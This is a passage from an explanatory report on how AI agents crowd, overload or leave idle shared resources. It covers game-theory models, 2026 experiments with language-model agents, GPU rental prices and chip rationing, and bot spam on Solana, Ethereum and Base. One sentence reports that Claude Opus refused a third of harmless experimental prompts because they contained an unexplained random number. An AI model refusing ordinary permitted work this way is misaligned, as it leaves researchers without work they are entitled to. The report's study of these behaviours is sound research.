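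This depends on the agents deciding independently. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always make the same choice. Mori and Johnson derive the variance of total demand:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The factor N − 1 appears because each agent's decision is correlated with those of all the others. With 1,000 agents, there are nearly half a million pairs, so even a tiny correlation adds up. If ρ is 0.05, the bracket equals about 51 and the standard deviation grows from 15.5 to 111. Average demand is still 400, but overload now occurs in roughly a third of rounds. It occurs in about 16% of rounds if ρ is 0.01, and in 1% even if ρ is only 0.001.

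These percentages assume that demand follows a bell curve, which the formula doesn't guarantee. Suppose that 22% of the time each agent follows a shared signal, such as a published forecast of how busy the service will be, and otherwise decides alone. If the signal is "go" in 40% of rounds, the correlation is again about 0.05. Whenever the signal is "go", about 532 agents turn up, so the resource is overloaded in 40% of rounds.

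Adding more agents and capacity in proportion doesn't solve this. With a million agents and room for 450,000, overload would practically never happen if the agents were independent, but would still happen about a third of the time with a correlation of 0.05. To bring the chance of overload back to 0.06% for the original 1,000 agents at that correlation, the owner would need room for about 760 instead of 450.

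AI agents are likely to make similar demands at the same time, because many are copies of the same model with similar instructions, read the same pages and start work on the same schedule. People's demand is also correlated, since they react to the same news, but they differ more in how they interpret it and how soon they act. How closely language models' choices match in practice has to be measured in experiments.

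Correlation can also be negative, which helps. If three agents take turns so that exactly one tries in each round, ρ is −1/2, the bracketed term is zero, and there is no overload or waste. Agents with different habits can come close to this without an agreement, because some tend to try when others don't. Mori and Johnson cite earlier research in which this variety mattered more for good results than how sophisticated the individual agents were.

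Real servers handle crowding better than the bar does, because requests that arrive over several seconds don't all collide and a short queue can hold a small excess until the server catches up. Agents also don't usually know N or C. The access game is therefore a poor model of ordinary browsing. It is a better model of events such as the opening of a concert sale or a price change, when thousands of agents may have to act before any can see what the others did.

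### Acting on old information

Checking how busy a service is before using it can cause overload if the information is out of date. Suppose 1,000 agents use two services that can each handle 600 agents. A status page shows which service is busier and updates once a minute. Every ten seconds, 10% of the agents on the service listed as busier move to the other one.

If the services start with 600 and 400 agents, the loads are nearly equal after 20 seconds. But the page still lists the first service as busier, so agents keep leaving it for another 40 seconds. By the end of the minute, the first service has about 319 agents and the second has 681, more than it can handle. The page then updates and agents start moving back. The swings settle into a pattern in which one service has 653 agents at the end of one minute and the other has 653 at the end of the next. Both are regularly overloaded, although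 together they have room for 1,200.

If the page updated every ten seconds, the busier service would have only about 526 agents once the swings had settled. Slower reactions would also lower the peak, which would settle at 576 with the original page and only 5% of agents moving each time. Agents' ability to switch services within seconds looks like an advantage to each owner, but it helps make the system unstable.

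Kephart, Hogg and Huberman studied this effect in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989), using programs that chose between resources with outdated and imperfect information. When the delays were long enough, this led to lasting oscillations and sometimes chaotic swings. Mori and Johnson cite experiments by Chmura and Pitz in which human players of congestion games also oscillated, often went to extremes and rarely settled into an equilibrium.

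In *Social Dilemmas and Internet Congestion* (1997), Huberman and Lukose used a related idea to explain short bursts of congestion on the early internet. Users who paid nothing for extra use had little reason to hold back until the network became slow. Many then gave up at about the same time, the network recovered, and they returned. Today's long-distance links have much more spare capacity than that network did, so similar bursts are now more likely at individual services. Many services avoid the problem in the status-page example because the operator assigns each request to a server and sees the loads almost immediately, but agents that choose between competing companies have no such operator.

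### How repeated play can sustain restraint

In the bandwidth-sharing game, players meet once and have no reason to care what happens afterwards. If they expect to meet again, each can take the best share for the group, 1/(2n), as long as everyone else has done so. Under this strategy, if anyone ever takes more, all of them switch permanently to the equilibrium share.

A player that keeps to the agreement earns 1/(4n) in every round. One that cheats earns ((n + 1)/(4n))² once and 1/(n + 1)² in each later round. Let δ be the chance that there is another round after the present one. Restraint is worthwhile if

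1/(4n) ≥ (1 − δ) × ((n + 1)/(4n))² + δ × 1/(n + 1)²

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1)

With ten players, δ must be at least 75%, or an average of about four rounds together. The minimum rises to 96% (about 27 rounds) with 100 players and 99.6% (about 250 rounds) with 1,000. Large groups can therefore sustain restraint in principle, but only if they expect to stay together for a long time.

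They also have to notice when someone takes too much, which is a bigger obstacle on the internet. An agent that finds a shop's website slow can't tell whether another agent broke an agreement, a crawler arrived or the shop's database has a fault. Carrying out the threat would hurt innocent players along with the cheat, so one false alarm would end the cooperation. Most users' agents visit a given shop only occasionally and never learn who else was there.

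Copies of one model might restrain themselves for another reason. If they have the same instructions and information, each can expect the others to choose as it does. It could then take the share that would be best if every agent took the same, which is 1/(2n). Under standard game theory, this reasoning fails because one player's choice doesn't change the others' choices. Even if the argument is sound, it wouldn't apply to agents built on different models.

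Athenarium's *The Tragedy of the Commons* summarises the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that groups of people regularly avoid the overuse these games predict. It also notes that players can change the game by agreeing on monitoring and punishments. Such agreements are hard to set up among millions of agents that come and go.

A few large AI vendors are better placed to hold back. With five players, δ has to be only 64%, or about three rounds, and the largest vendors send requests to the same popular websites every day. Their restraint would also benefit the people who share those sites, though not every agreement to hold back benefits outsiders. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* uses almost the same equations for companies that sell the same product, where the players' best outcome is a cartel that limits production and raises the price for everyone else.

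## What language-model agents do when they share a limited resource

Language models may not behave like the players in these games, because training gives them habits and they can misjudge what others will do. In 2026, several research groups had language models play the access game and similar games, and measured how often the resource was overloaded or wasted. The agents often did worse than purely self-interested players would be expected to do. Some groups of agents asked for far too much, while others left a working server idle.

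### Asking too often

Mori and Johnson ran the access game 43 times, with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them. Each run lasted 30 to 100 rounds. The prompt gave each agent the number of players and the capacity, and instructed it to score as many points as possible. The agents couldn't communicate, but after each round they learned how many had tried to use the resource.

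The comparison of model sizes used four agents sharing a resource with room for two. Agents built on larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for agents built on smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). Agents that each tried to use it at random with probability C/N (here 1/2) would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

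That baseline is demanding, because it is good for the system and these agents had instructions to look after themselves. An agent facing three others that each try with probability p wins with probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p) if it tries and p³ if it stays away. The two are equal when p is about 0.65, so four self-interested players who choose independently would each try about that often and overload the resource in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as such players, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

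The gap in overload rates between larger and smaller models may not be due to model size. In other runs, three agents built on larger models competed for a resource with room for one, and Mori and Johnson gave all three the same personality description, a sentence or two long. Cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, agents that expected recent patterns to continue in 81%, and optimists in 89%. The random baseline for these runs is 25.9%, and the equilibrium rate is 50%. Changing the description therefore changed the overload rate by as much as 64 percentage points, more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs varied several things at once, so differences in personality or in added randomness could explain part of that gap.

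The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. Because there is room for two agents, an overload requires at least three of the four to try, so the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models in a cluster of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. Even if the other 23 agents in the cluster never contributed to one, the cluster's average would be over 23%. If both results describe the same runs, at least one of them is wrong.

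The personality runs don't support Mori and Johnson's suggestion that capable models overload the resource because they reason alike and so act together. By the paper's own measure, the agents' choices were no more correlated than those of a control group that flipped coins. The optimists caused overloads because each of them tried to use the resource nearly all the time.

The three "tribes" in the paper are statistical clusters of agents that behaved alike, and their members did not recognise one another or act together. The clusters show how uneven access can be. Nearly half of the 154 agents tried to use the resource in about 85% of rounds and seldom succeeded. Another quarter tried in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait averaged 73.5 rounds.

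Agents also overuse a resource when they can choose how much to ask for. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power (a TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second). Five agents, which produced images, text, video, code and voice, each requested between 2 and 8 TFLOPS per round. When the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)². If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If all five ask for 8, each gets only 2, and half the server's power is wasted.

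If one agent asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. Asking for 8 is the best choice in any single round, whatever the others do. The incentive to overuse is therefore stronger than in the bandwidth-sharing game, where a player's best choice is to take less as the link fills up.

Huang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt. One ranked the agent's own quality above avoiding throttling, one reversed the order, and one gave both goals without ranking them. Each version ran three times, for five rounds each time. The server worked more efficiently under the second and third versions than under the first, but none of them avoided throttling altogether. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back, although a report after each round showed all of them how much the server had reduced their shares. Fifteen rounds per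 version are too few to show whether the agents would have learned restraint, but the result agrees with the personality runs. Instructions can change how much agents overuse a resource without keeping them within its limit.

### Does intelligence make it worse?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, bases a broad claim on very small models. Seven agents shared a resource that could serve between one and six of them. The agents ran on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, which have 124 to 410 million weights, compared with a trillion for Kimi K2.6.

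These agents forecast attendance without reasoning about the game. In each round, software fed the model a string of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and read off the probability that the model gave to each possible next number. The software then added up the probabilities of all numbers no greater than C to estimate the probability that there would be room. A "follower" tried to use the resource with that probability, an "anti-follower" tried with one minus that probability, and other agents used probabilities in between.

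Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each flips a coin that comes up "try" with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 3 | Different models, all followers |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt to results |
| 5 | The same as level 4, with code that sorts agents into groups |

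Level 1 overloaded the resource least often when it was scarce, while levels 4 and 5 did best when it was plentiful, with overload close to zero. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson concludes that sophistication usually hurts below that point and helps above it.

A table in the paper describes level 1, the winner under scarcity, as identical language models, but the methods describe a coin flip with its probability set to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. This setting makes average demand equal to capacity. The models at levels 3 to 5 never see C. The software uses C to turn their forecasts into decisions, but no mechanism adjusts total demand to match it. Johnson recommends cheap, identical software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but this would work only if somebody gave the software both numbers. The comparison is therefore better evidence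 of the value of knowing the capacity than of the harm done by intelligence.

The same crossover appears without any models. The table below compares the level 1 rule with seven agents that have no information about the resource and each flip a fair coin.

| Capacity for seven agents | Overload with a coin set to C/N | Overload with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
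| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The fair coin does worse up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, so these columns also cross near C/N = 0.5. At a capacity of one, the fair coin overloads the resource in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% that Johnson measured for level 5. The two rates are close because about three or four of Johnson's level 5 agents tried to use the resource in a typical round, even when there was room for more. Any population that behaves this way, intelligent or not, will overload a small resource and leave a large one partly empty.

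Johnson also reports that some agents benefited from the failure. At a capacity of one, the favoured agents at level 5 won 84.2% of the time, while the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. But an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. With overloads this frequent, most of the favoured agents' wins must have come from staying away, so they got little of the resource.

At a capacity of two, sorting agents into groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4, so not every added feature made things worse. The experiment shows that learning and variety don't help much under scarcity if agents aren't aiming at the available capacity. The paper's claim about more capable models relies on the poorly controlled comparison by Mori and Johnson.

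### Same input, same choice

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a fairer test of its effect. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) does this with a task in which each agent decides alone whether to take part. The group's loss grows with the squared difference between the fraction that takes part and a target, such as one third. The prompt also contains an identifier, a long random string of digits unrelated to the task.

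With reasoning on, the models' decisions depended on the identifier. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly took part when the identifier, read as a number, fell in the lowest third of the possible range. They were in effect using it as a random draw, although nobody had told them to. With reasoning off, Sol and two other models followed no such rule.

This habit works well if each agent has its own identifier. In groups of four with private identifiers, the loss was slightly below what independent random choices would give. When all four agents received the same identifier, the groups were unanimous 91% of the time with Sol and 88% with Gemini, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times the independent level, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 under the formula for correlated demand.

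Agents can still make the same choice when their identifiers differ. One common identifier format begins with the creation time, which currently puts every identifier near the bottom of the range. Agents with these identifiers took part more than 90% of the time, although the target was one third. When the agents in a group shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous even though the agents had been told to choose at random and independently of each other.

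The effect weakened when Ezaki and colleagues renamed the identifier so that it seemed to belong to a record rather than to the agent, and 21 of their 89 advance predictions failed. They also found that Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier more than 90% of the time. Combining models from different vendors may therefore add less variety in behavior than it seems to, though the researchers did not test mixed groups.

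Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari also studied the effect of a shared message in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026). Fifty agents built on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads on each of 60 days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react, but the agents saw different messages.

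| Message to the agents | Average trip | How the group behaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly everyone changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | The crowd swung between roads, less sharply |
| The name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | The roads stayed close to balance |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on one road |

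The warning made the agents expect a crowd on the recommended road, so they avoided it and it stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, so the split was not a Nash equilibrium and self-interest doesn't explain it. The agents had their own recent travel times, yet all ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 days.

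Other models reacted in the same direction but less strongly. The warning added about three minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and five with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck with reasoning on, even when the tip came without a warning, and did not get stuck with reasoning off. Across these experiments, reasoning sometimes spread agents out and sometimes led them to make the same choice, and smarter agents did not consistently do better or worse.

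People did much better than the agents. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw travel times or the tip with its warning. GPT-5.4 mini groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning. Some people nearly always followed the report and others nearly always did the opposite, which may have kept the roads balanced. The two studies took place at different times, and only the people earned money for faster trips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

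In mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' 80. The agents crowded one another, and people could benefit because the game always had a second road. A person who needs a particular online shop has no alternative when agents overload its server.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* that the way software describes a situation to agents can also determine whether they act together. Seventeen agents on a circle read where the others were and chose to move forward, stay or move back. When agents built on GPT-5.4 mini read a short numerical summary, they gathered in one place in all 12 runs in which their choices pulled them together. When they read a histogram, they never did. At the stronger of the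 two settings, agents built on Claude Haiku did the reverse. The agents had no goal and no resource to share, so the experiment is not direct evidence about overload. But it suggests that an operator who tests a status page with one model can't assume that another will react the same way.

### Leaving capacity unused

Agents can also fail by leaving available capacity unused. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested several current models in a setting closer to the internet than the other games. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline and could send it to either of two simulated servers. Server B could complete two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered with room for six, but the public status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down.

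Server A was listed as down but was working, and an agent could discover this only by trying it. In a controlled version of the experiment, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never did so in 1,152 decisions unless the prompt included a 69-word explanation that a failed server might recover. Even with the explanation, their choices depended on the layout of the status report. When the report gave a separate observation time for each server and labelled its values as delayed, Luna chose server A 58% of the time and Haiku 99%. With a shorter layout that held the same capacity figures, they almost never chose it.

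In full runs with the short layout, in which agents could see how many requests had succeeded, explaining what they could and couldn't infer from an old report cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%. A reminder of the existing rules, of similar length, helped far less, so much of the waste came from agents not knowing how to interpret old reports.

Agents then crowded onto the server they had discovered. In the last round of another controlled version, nine jobs were left and the two servers could complete eight between them, six at A and two at B. After the agents read that a request to A had succeeded, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost all their requests there. About six jobs finished, none of them at B. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9 jobs on average.

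An agent that joined eight others at A had a two-thirds chance of finishing its job, while B would certainly have served it. Self-interested players who knew the numbers and chose at random with the best odds for themselves would complete 7.29 jobs on average, about 9% below the maximum. Four of the five models fell about 25% short of it. As on the two roads, most of the loss came from agents making the same choice. Telling the agents that nine of them remained did not fix this. Haiku still sent every request to A, while Luna spread out more with one layout and less with the other.

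Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 with Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. In a further test using the same set of numbers, Sol and Gemini each completed 7.25 jobs when agents in a group had different numbers, but only 5.1 and 5.5 when everyone in a group had the same number. The overall share of requests sent to each server hardly changed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. The numbers had little effect on Luna and Haiku, and Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one.

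Shared information also made the agents swing between servers. In a version without any failure, Luna's agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight that were still waiting all went back to A. This happened in each of 12 groups. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman described this oscillation in 1989. The jobs finished sooner when the counts were hidden.

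The experiment was designed to expose these failures. All nine agents in the last round read the same prompt and had only one chance left. With a second chance, or with six jobs instead of nine, crowding onto A wasted nothing. The models' responses also varied between batches. Luna's share of requests to A under one unchanged prompt ranged from 27% to 52%, so the percentages are not fixed properties of a model.

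### Larger groups, shared stocks and communication

In 2024, a test called GovSim had language-model agents draw on a common stock that could be permanently used up, to see whether they would preserve it. Ezaki and colleagues cite it as evidence that groups of such agents struggle to preserve shared resources. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers repeated the test in other languages or added a way to punish overuse.

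Willis and colleagues tested newer models in groups of up to 256. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy that was either selfish or good for the group, and then to write it as a program. The programs played three games, including one with a shared resource such as a forest. If all players take a modest share, the resource grows back completely after each of the 20 rounds. If they all take twice that much, they destroy it in the first round and earn a tenth as much in total.

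A larger group makes restraint harder in this game because each player has less effect on the stock. When the stock is full, one greedy player reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by only 0.2% in a group of 256, which the player would hardly notice.

The models differed substantially in how well each one's strategies did together. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings ended up low. This result reflects competition among users as much as the models themselves, because the simulated users decide whether to ask for a selfish agent. Willis and colleagues present it as the direction in which such competition pushes users, and they don't predict how fast real users would follow.

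Writing the strategy once as a program is also like an agent leaving a script running. The common stock is more like the supply of free websites than like a server. The supply of websites can shrink permanently if bot traffic makes them too expensive to run, while a server has its full capacity again a second after the load disappears.

Mori and Johnson describe an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 communicating agents played a version of the El Farol problem, where each agent decides whether to visit a bar with limited capacity. The agents formed social groups, but communication did not solve the problem, and attendance settled slightly above capacity. A 20-agent experiment about visiting a bar is weak evidence about software that could exchange exact schedules and might agree to take turns.

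### From small games to the internet

Agents with the same model and the same input tend to make the same choice, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to the internet. Four of the experiments show some form of it, with models from three companies. It would matter most online when a public signal, such as a report that a failed service is back, reaches many agents at once. The road experiment suggests that small differences between agents may not be enough to prevent this, since those agents had different travel histories and still crowded onto one road.

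In ordinary browsing, users give their agents different tasks at different times, and an agent looking for a washing machine has little in common with one booking a train. The correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 comes from agents that read the same identifier, so it would be wrong to apply it to all the agents that visit a website in a day.

The overload rates don't carry over to real servers, because they depend on the number of agents, the capacity, the scoring and the personality in the prompt, and because the access game lacks a real server's queue. The games can also understate the harm. In the server experiment, rejecting a request used none of the server's capacity and the next round began with full capacity, so retries could not keep the server overloaded as they do in a metastable failure.

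In real products, the vendor's software also makes some of these decisions, as the tests by Chen and colleagues showed. Even if a model's agents crowd onto one server in a game, the vendor's software might choose the server in a product.

All of these experiments ran in simulated environments, and two research groups wrote six of the eight papers, so independent replications would be valuable. A more informative test would send thousands of agents from several vendors, working for different users, to a real website that slows down under load while people are also using it. Researchers could then measure how many requests each task creates, how closely the agents' requests coincide, and whether the agents send requests less often when the site slows down.

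## Competition for computing power and money

The agents in those experiments paid nothing for their requests. Somebody has to pay for the chips that real agents run on, and many real agents are used to make or save money. Competition for chips usually ends without disrupting the network, because owners who can't or won't pay stop running their copies. But agents competing for money can flood a network when one more request costs almost nothing and improves an agent's chance of winning.

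### Who gets the chips

Most owners of agents pay a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model, either by the token or through a monthly subscription. Others rent chips by the hour and run an open model on them. A small model can also run on the owner's computer, where it competes only with the owner's other programs.

When customers want more copies than the chips can run, the operator has to ration them. It can raise the price, give each customer a quota or make requests wait in a queue.

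Suppose a data centre can run 1,000 copies of an AI agent, and customers want 1,500 at 10 cents an hour. The operator raises the price, perhaps to 20 cents, until customers drop 500 of those copies. No requests fail, and websites are not disrupted. But the copies that keep running are those whose owners will pay the most, and they may not be the most useful. A trading firm can afford ten copies that check each other's calculations, while a student gives up the one helping with an essay.

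The effect of higher chip rents depends on what an agent is used for. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 chips can serve between 300 and 3,600 copies of a model working as agents. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, a copy costs between 8 and 96 cents an hour. Doubling the rent would matter little to a company that uses the agent in place of an employee, but it could easily stop someone on a low income from using one for errands.

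GPU rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring that the price of renting an H100 had gone up by 40%. It attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and its coding agent, Claude Code, to the popularity of open models, and to AI companies that had raised money and wanted chips. By October, rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

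In November, Nvidia said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice the original price, according to *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Nvidia sells the chips and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so both stand to benefit from reports of strong demand.

The exact size of the increase is uncertain because there is no single price. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that built up within a few weeks late in the year.

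Higher rents didn't necessarily make agents more expensive to use. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, and that the extra use this encouraged had pushed rents up. Both can happen if each chip produces many more tokens. If rents rise by 60% and token prices fall by 60%, a chip has to produce four times as many tokens to cover the same share of its rent. Competition for chips was therefore probably worse for people who rented them than for those who bought tokens.

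On 26 March 2026, Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, announced that Claude subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, though weekly limits stayed the same. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they wouldn't have hit before, according to TechRadar's *Claude serre la vis sur son utilisation aux heures de pointe* (2026). Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* lists missed deadlines and stalled projects among the complaints that followed.

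Shihipar advised users to move token-heavy background jobs to off-peak hours. This suits agents better than people, since a coding agent can work through the night. PYMNTS's *AI Usage Limits Are Becoming the New Reality for Consumers* reports that Anthropic had encouraged the same shift earlier that month by temporarily doubling its off-peak limits. The industry also rationed use by capping daily prompts and switching heavy users to weaker models.

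Anthropic also blocked outside tools that posed as its own software to get round the limits on flat-rate subscriptions. Subscribers who pay a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, so the vendor has to limit it.

A clear quota is much less likely than a failing server to cause a retry storm, because an agent that knows when its allowance resets gains nothing by asking earlier. The shortage mainly affects other customers of the same vendor, including ordinary chatbot users. Websites may benefit, because an agent waiting for its model isn't loading pages unless it has left a script running.

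### One prize and 10,000 requests

Suppose a shop offers one item at $100 below its resale value, and the first valid request gets it. Network delays vary slightly between requests, so a bot can't be sure its request will arrive first. It can improve its chances by sending a second copy, much as someone can by buying a second lottery ticket.

For simplicity, assume the shop draws one request at random and each request costs its sender one cent. With T requests, each has an expected value of $100/T. At 1,000 requests, each is worth 10 cents, so new competitors have good reason to join. They stop joining when a request is worth only the cent it costs, at T = 10,000. The competitors have then spent a total of $100 to win $100, and the shop has received 10,000 requests for one sale.

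The total is somewhat lower if there are only a few competitors, because an owner with many tickets is partly competing against itself. An owner that holds x of the T tickets wins with probability x/T. One more ticket raises this by about (T − x)/T², so the owner keeps buying until

$100 × (T − x)/T² = $0.01

With n equal competitors, x is T/n, and the total comes to 10,000 × (n − 1)/n.

| Competing owners | Total requests | Total spent | Profit for each owner |
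|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.01 | $99.99 |
| 2 | 5,000 | $50 | $25 |
| 10 | 9,000 | $90 | $1 |
| 100 | 9,900 | $99 | $0.01 |

Most of the change in the total number of requests comes from going from one owner to two. Beyond that, the total depends mainly on the prize divided by the cost of a request. Most websites charge nothing per request, and sending one with a simple script might cost a thousandth of a cent. The limit would then be 10 million requests. The example shop, which can build 50 pages per second, could handle 10,000 requests in under four minutes, but 10 million would take more than two days.

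The bots that apparently raced for new box-office figures at The-Numbers.com had a similar incentive. The best records of such races come from blockchains, which keep a public list of the transactions they process.

### Trading bots on blockchains

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On the Solana blockchain, computers called validators check new transactions and add them to the record in batches, or blocks. Users pay a fee for each transaction.

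On 14 September 2021, a project named Grape Protocol began selling a new token on Solana, and bots flooded the network with transactions. According to the Solana Foundation's *9-14 Network Outage Initial Overview* (2021), these transactions went into a queue with no memory limit. Validators ran out of memory and crashed. The network was offline for 17 hours, until the operators of more than 1,000 validators coordinated an upgrade and restart.

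On 30 April 2022, bots again overloaded the Solana blockchain, this time while competing for an NFT, a unique digital collectible, sold at a fixed price to the first buyer to get through. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) reports 6 million transactions per second, with more than 100 gigabits of traffic per second reaching individual machines. The network stopped producing blocks for seven hours. The foundation found no sign of a deliberate attack.

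A single 400-gigabit port could carry four times that traffic. The validators failed because they ran out of memory. So many transactions arrived that the messages validators use to agree on earlier blocks didn't get through, and unfinished versions of the record piled up. In both outages, restarting the machines wasn't enough because the backlog was too large for them to process. Everyone on Solana lost service, including people who had no interest in the token or the collectible.

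The foundation planned to let validators slow down senders, reserve network capacity for established participants and let users pay extra for priority. It also partly blamed the fixed price. If the seller had started with a high price and lowered it until someone bought, buyers would have had much less reason to send thousands of copies the moment the sale opened.

The Ethereum blockchain let users bid for priority. In 2018, bots were racing to exploit price differences between exchanges, and Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded their bids in *Flash Boys 2.0*. In one race, two bots competed to fill an order that offered ten times the market price for a token, apparently because of a typo. The first to fill it would make about $267. The bots repeatedly raised their bids, sending 42 and 43 of them in about 13 seconds.

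The race ended after five seconds, by which time the winning bid was more than five times the opening one. The winner paid a fee of about $5, and the loser paid roughly $1.50 for its failed attempt. Only two transactions entered Ethereum's permanent record, because each new bid replaced the same bot's previous one, but the computers that relayed the bids still had to handle many of the replaced bids.

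The bots also kept much more of the prize than the lottery predicts. Across about 139,000 such trades, the winner's median profit was 65% of the revenue. Most of these opportunities had only one bidder, but winners usually did well against competitors too. Daian and colleagues suspect that the bots were engaged in a kind of tacit cooperation. The researchers' cost figures may leave out some failed attempts, so the true profits were probably lower.

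Very low transaction fees brought the duplicates back on Base and Optimism. These networks are rollups, which process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and store a record of them there. Bots on these networks can't see other users' transactions before they go through, so they send their own blindly. Each one contains a small program that checks prices on several exchanges and trades only if it finds a profit.

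Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* examines one bot on Base that made about 350 failed attempts for every success. In the paper's example, a successful trade earned 12 cents and cost 2 cents in fees. If that was typical, the bot could break even only if each failure cost no more than about 0.03 cents. For each successful trade, the network did about 650 times as much computing as the trade itself needed.

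Flashbots reports that such bots accounted for about 56% of the computing work on Base in February 2025 and paid 14% of the fees. Flashbots designs auctions for transaction order and recommends them as the solution, so its figures need an independent check. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* provides one for the first quarter of 2025. It attributes 51% of the work on Base and 55% on Optimism to bots that trade on price differences, but only about 7% on Arbitrum, another rollup.

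These were peak levels on Base. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts the 2025 average at about a quarter on both Base and Arbitrum. Flashbots found that two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam on Base. The lottery can be wasteful even with few participants, since two owners already send half the maximum.

Adding capacity didn't get rid of the congestion. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput by more than two-thirds, and Flashbots found that bots took almost all of the increase. In *Blockspace Under Pressure*, Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period and estimated that bots took about half of the added capacity. They also found that a 1% increase in Base's capacity target was associated with a 1.64% increase in spam. The waste also affected companies outside the network. Several services for searching blockchain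 records, including Etherscan, announced that they would end free automated access to Base data because the volume cost them too much.

### What higher fees achieved

A minimum fee costs a bot that sends duplicates much more than it costs an ordinary user. If the fee rises by a tenth of a cent, a person making one payment pays only that much more, but a bot that fails 350 times for each success pays another 35 cents. That is nearly three times the 12 cents that the bot on Base earned.

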